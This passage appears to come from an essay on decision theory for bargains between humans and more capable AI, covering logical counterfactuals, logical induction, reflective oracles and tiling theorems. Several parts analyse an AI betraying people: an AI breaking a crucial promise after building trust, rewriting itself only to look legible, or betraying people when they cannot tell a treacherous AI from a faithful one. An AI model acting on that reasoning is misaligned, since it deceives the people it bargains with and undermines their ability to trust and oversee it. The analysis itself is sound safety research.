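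The second half of P is true but useless. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason. Thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake, since a long search allows the agent to find the proof. Demski and Garrabrant admit that the program is slightly rigged, because a proof can only lead it to take the $5. If it acted on whichever comparison it proved first, its choice would depend on its search order.

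Switching from proofs to probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. If an agent is certain it won't take the $10, it gives that act a probability of zero, so calculating what to expect from the act means dividing zero by zero. The agent could avoid this by keeping a little doubt about what it will do, but Soares and Fallenstein describe how this can go wrong. Suppose an agent would take the best act only if cosmic rays had damaged its hardware. Given that it takes that act, it should expect to be damaged, and it would pay a good deal to have itself reset. The agent needs to know what would follow from the act, but the probabilities reflect what usually accompanies it.

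The proof-searching version of UDT described earlier avoids the trap when it considers its own choices. If it could prove that it would not adopt some policy, it could also prove that this policy led to the best possible payoff. It would then adopt the policy, so its axioms would have proved something false. But this protection doesn't extend to other agents. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same method to a program that always picks "low" for a payoff of 1, when it could have had 2 for "medium" or 3 for "high". Because the program provably never picks "medium", the statement "if it picks medium, it gets 3" is true, and the method can recommend "medium".

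A stronger agent in a bargain has to reason about this kind of case. In the number game, it can prove that the human writes 9. Every statement of the form "if the human writes 5, then X" is then true in ordinary logic, so ordinary logic can't help the agent work out whether a different policy of its own would have changed what the human wrote.

In a second test, the opponent copies the agent's choice 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. With the standard payoffs, the agent should cooperate, because cooperating yields an average of 1.6 and defecting yields 1.4. This is easy to calculate for anyone who knows the opponent's rule, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that a complete theory would have to find the connection between the two choices by itself, even when the opponent relies on an imperfect model of the agent and never refers to the agent's code. A weaker agent's model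 of a stronger one will nearly always be of this kind.

Recent work has clarified parts of the problem. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes structural equations, which express each variable as a function of others, as a common foundation for CDT and EDT. Somebody still has to write down the equations, and for LDT the hard part is discovering which computations belong in the same equation. In *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, Huang and Wen (2026) develop a logic in which a conditional with an impossible first half can be false, so that they can distinguish "if Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" from "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured". In their system, such a conditional is true if its second half holds in all the worlds that a selection function picks out, and some of those worlds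 may violate the laws of logic. But they take the selection function as given. Depending on the function, either "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 10" or "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0" can come out true, so an agent would need a reason to use a function that makes the first one true.

### Calculations too long to finish

A bounded agent also needs sensible probabilities for the results of calculations it can't complete. For example, a weaker agent might have the full code of a stronger one but never be able to run it. If the program uses no randomness, its output follows logically from its code. Ordinary probability theory requires certainty about every logical consequence of what one knows, so the weaker agent would have to assign the stronger one's cooperation a probability of 0 or 1, with no way to know which.

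The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker could guarantee a profit from anyone who broke them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains why this standard is too strict for unfinished calculations. A bookmaker who has computed the billionth digit of π can always beat someone who thinks it equally likely to be odd or even, although that belief is reasonable. Logical induction, the method behind Demski's policy selection, requires only that an agent's probabilities be hard to exploit for bettors whose strategies are simple to describe and quick to compute.

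This is the best account available of beliefs about unfinished calculations, but it doesn't specify which results an updateless agent should act on. Demski and colleagues use a problem called counterfactual mugging to illustrate what is missing. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. With a fair coin, a policy of paying earns $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

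Now suppose that the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and that the agent first sees some practice tosses. They suggest that heads has a probability of 95%. What the agent should do depends on how the predictor reasons:

- If the predictor considers what the agent would do after seeing these particular tosses, paying costs $9.50 on average and brings in $5. The agent should refuse. It should pay only when the probability of heads is below 10/11.
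- If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses that the agent might have seen, a policy of always paying earns $45 on average, just as with a fair coin. The agent should pay whatever the tosses suggest.

The agent should therefore use the evidence only if the predictor does. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way. An agent that has simulated a weak predictor would ignore the result when deciding how many boxes to take, because the predictor had no access to it. In other cases, it would use everything it had worked out.

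They don't know how to achieve this. An updateless agent has to compare everything it might have observed, but it isn't clear what counts as observing a calculation. If an observation is the agent's whole state of belief, the sentence describing it is longer than any sentence a logical inductor has assigned a probability so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a fix for this particular problem. Demski and Soto developed a version of UDT for agents with limited computing time, but Demski and colleagues call it "not a very good one".

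A weaker agent would need more than better probabilities to cooperate safely. As with near copies, it needs two estimates of the stronger agent's chance of cooperating, one if the weaker agent cooperates and one if it defects. One estimate always concerns an act the weaker agent doesn't take, so the theory of beliefs can't be completed without a theory of logical counterfactuals.

### Agents that model each other

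When two agents try to predict each other, each needs beliefs that allow for the other as it actually is, including the other's own beliefs about it. Economists call the problem of finding such beliefs the grain-of-truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if each player in a repeated game gives positive probability to what the others actually do, the players will learn to predict one another and their play will come close to a Nash equilibrium.

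It is hard to find a set of strategies for which this holds. Suppose each player lists the strategies the other might use and works out its own best reply. That reply may not be on the other player's list. Adding it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best reply, which may be missing from the first player's list. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small list that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every strategy on it cooperates until some chosen round and then defects, but defects at once and for good if either player defects earlier. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is also on the list. Nothing so simple works for richer sets of strategies, and later theorems seemed to rule out a general solution.

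Simulation doesn't avoid the difficulty, because agents that run each other's programs may never finish. Some games, such as matching pennies, add a further problem. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If either player could be sure what the other would show, the other would have a reason to switch.

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein and others introduced in 2015, make mutual prediction consistent. A program can query the oracle about whether any program, including itself, will give a certain output with probability above a number p. The oracle answers correctly if the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p. Suppose a program queries whether it is more likely to output heads than tails, then outputs the opposite of what the answer predicts. Either fixed answer would be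 wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs heads exactly half the time, so the rules allow the random answer. Neither agent has to simulate the other, because both query the same oracle.

Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to reasonable beliefs about the set. Players who start with these beliefs and know which repeated game they are playing eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the game, or even that other players exist, they can still learn to play near-best replies by repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acting on it for a while. The theorems that seemed to rule this out assumed that some predictable strategy could roughly imitate any random one, which isn't true of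 this set.

This solves the grain-of-truth problem as economists stated it, but it gives all the players the same oracle and so leaves out the difference in capability that matters here. A computer can approximate the oracle with a series of guesses that eventually become correct, but it can't determine when they have. The players also need many rounds to learn, and the equilibrium they converge on need not be cooperative. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma however patient the players are.

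*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers an alternative more favourable to cooperation. Its ideal agents predict their own acts along with everything else, using a device other than a reflective oracle. They also consider worlds with short descriptions more likely. A world containing two copies of one program has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated programs, so these agents start out expecting others to resemble them. In the long run, each agent's policy is nearly the best one given its own beliefs. Some of those beliefs are about what would happen if it acted differently, and experience may never test them. An agent that always cooperates with a much stronger one could go on believing that defection would leave it much worse off, whether or not this is true.

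A weaker agent might not need a complete model of the stronger one. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies the prediction of sequences in which only some digits follow a rule. For example, every second digit might repeat the one before it, while the others follow no pattern. The standard ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction, can fail to learn this rule, but Kusum proves that a version with a reflective oracle learns it. Similarly, a weaker agent might be able to learn that a stronger one keeps its promises, even if nothing else about it is predictable.

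Kusum's theorem limits how much any simple rule can outperform the predictor over a whole sequence, but it doesn't rule out a single large error. An AI could keep its first thousand promises and then break the most important one, and a predictor that had learned to trust it would wrongly expect it to keep that one too.

### Promises that survive change

An AI that makes a bargain with people may be far more capable by the time it has to keep its side. A theory that supports such bargains has to describe an agent that would keep its word and would not want to turn itself into an agent that breaks it. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the general case, in which an agent builds a successor much more intelligent than itself. In one sense the first agent has all the power, because it decides what to build, but in another sense the successor does, because it is so much smarter.

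For agents that rely on proof, Löb's theorem makes this kind of trust very difficult. Suppose an agent builds a successor that has the same axioms and acts only when it has proved that the act is safe. The first agent knows that everything its successor does will be provably safe. To conclude that it will actually be safe, the first agent would have to prove that whatever its axioms prove is true, which it can't do. It could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would reason less well than the one before.

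Demski and colleagues avoid this obstacle by considering agents that maximize expected payoffs without requiring proof. They say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them. They give three main results for UDT.

The first is for a version of UDT that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that payoffs depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how it reaches its decisions. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is then another that produces the same behaviour, and so the same payoff, without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because one calculation settles everything in advance and no earlier agent has to trust a later one.

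The second result concerns a version that chooses one act at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it pressed green the first time is less than one in three, it will press red the second time. The theorem assumes that the agent never faces problems like this, which comes close to assuming that its later choices deserve trust.

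The third result is more realistic, because the agent knows what rule its later self will follow without knowing what that self will do. But each self-modification can change only one of the agent's responses. The agent must also estimate how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is.

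They describe these theorems as sketches that are far from giving practical advice. The assumption that only behaviour affects payoffs is also doubtful when the agents are unequal. People might agree to deal only with an AI whose code they can understand. They would then treat a legible AI differently from an illegible one that behaves identically. The first two theorems would no longer apply, and the AI could have a reason to rewrite itself, either to become easier to read or just to look that way.

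If an AI doesn't care about people and its properties tile, meaning that they persist when it modifies itself or builds successors, it will go on not caring about people. Tiling theorems could therefore help people rely on an AI's promise only if the AI already had a reason to keep it.

### Is there a simple theory to find?

Kokotajlo, who described the commitment race, doubts that filling these gaps one at a time will be enough. There may be no simple algorithm like CDT, EDT or UDT that does well among many different agents that learn about one another, modify themselves and make commitments over a long period. Many ordinary people might do better than the best such algorithm. Kokotajlo still hopes this is wrong.

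If it is right, researchers could start from something more complicated. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a wise person with good tools and plenty of time, then looking for flaws in how that person would decide. Another suggestion is to start from an agent that has a firm rule against letting others exploit it and applies that rule to its reasoning as well as its acts. It could also learn from history, since people have often had to deal with rivals who had different ideas of fairness.

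One critic replied that would-be exploiters may not respond to such a rule, which is also the objection to the Fair Policy. Kokotajlo largely accepted this, but still expected advanced AI to handle such conflicts better than people do. Another participant asked why AI that learned from people, or deferred to them, would do any better.

Existing results don't settle whether a simple theory is possible. Critch and colleagues note that researchers still have trouble predicting the outcome of a single game between two fully specified programs. Theorists may therefore be some way from knowing what a good algorithm would have to do in a population of learning agents, let alone whether a simple one exists.

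### What no decision theory can supply

Even a complete theory would only tell an agent how to get what it wants, given how others respond to it. It couldn't change what the agent wants or make others respond when they can't. For each way in which agents can be unequal, some of what cooperation needs has to come from elsewhere:

| The weaker side's problem | What a better theory could supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
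|---|---|---|
| It can't predict the stronger agent | How accurate its predictions need to be, and about what | The ability to make those predictions |
| It has little computing time or weak axioms | Policies for the stronger agent that are easy to verify | Enough time and strong enough axioms to verify them |
| It can't tell whether a promise will last | Designs for agents that keep promises as they change | Evidence that a particular AI has such a design |
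| It can't punish betrayal | Which agreements each side would have reason to keep | Something the stronger agent would lose by betraying it |
| The stronger agent doesn't care about it | How an agent that cared a little should act | The caring |

A better theory of logical counterfactuals would not solve the release problem. If people are as likely to release a treacherous AI as a faithful one, the AI does better by betraying them, and the better theory would only make the AI more certain of this.

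Improving an AI's decision theory could make it less cooperative. Some of the language models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated because of similarity scores that came from coin tosses. A model that understood which choices depended on its own would have defected. People may already benefit from this kind of confusion without knowing it, and more capable systems might not share it.

A theory that had the AI choose as if it might have been human wouldn't supply the goals by itself either. People would have to build the AI to follow that theory, so its concern for them would come from how they built it. This would be much the same as giving it kinder goals, and they would need the same skill to be sure they had succeeded.

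Theory could still help people gain insight of their own, since a theorem about agents that keep their promises would list the features to look for. But the theorem would apply only to agents with a certain design, and somebody would have to establish that a particular AI had that design. In the release problem, people who become better at recognizing treachery can safely ask for a larger share, even if the AI's decision theory doesn't change.
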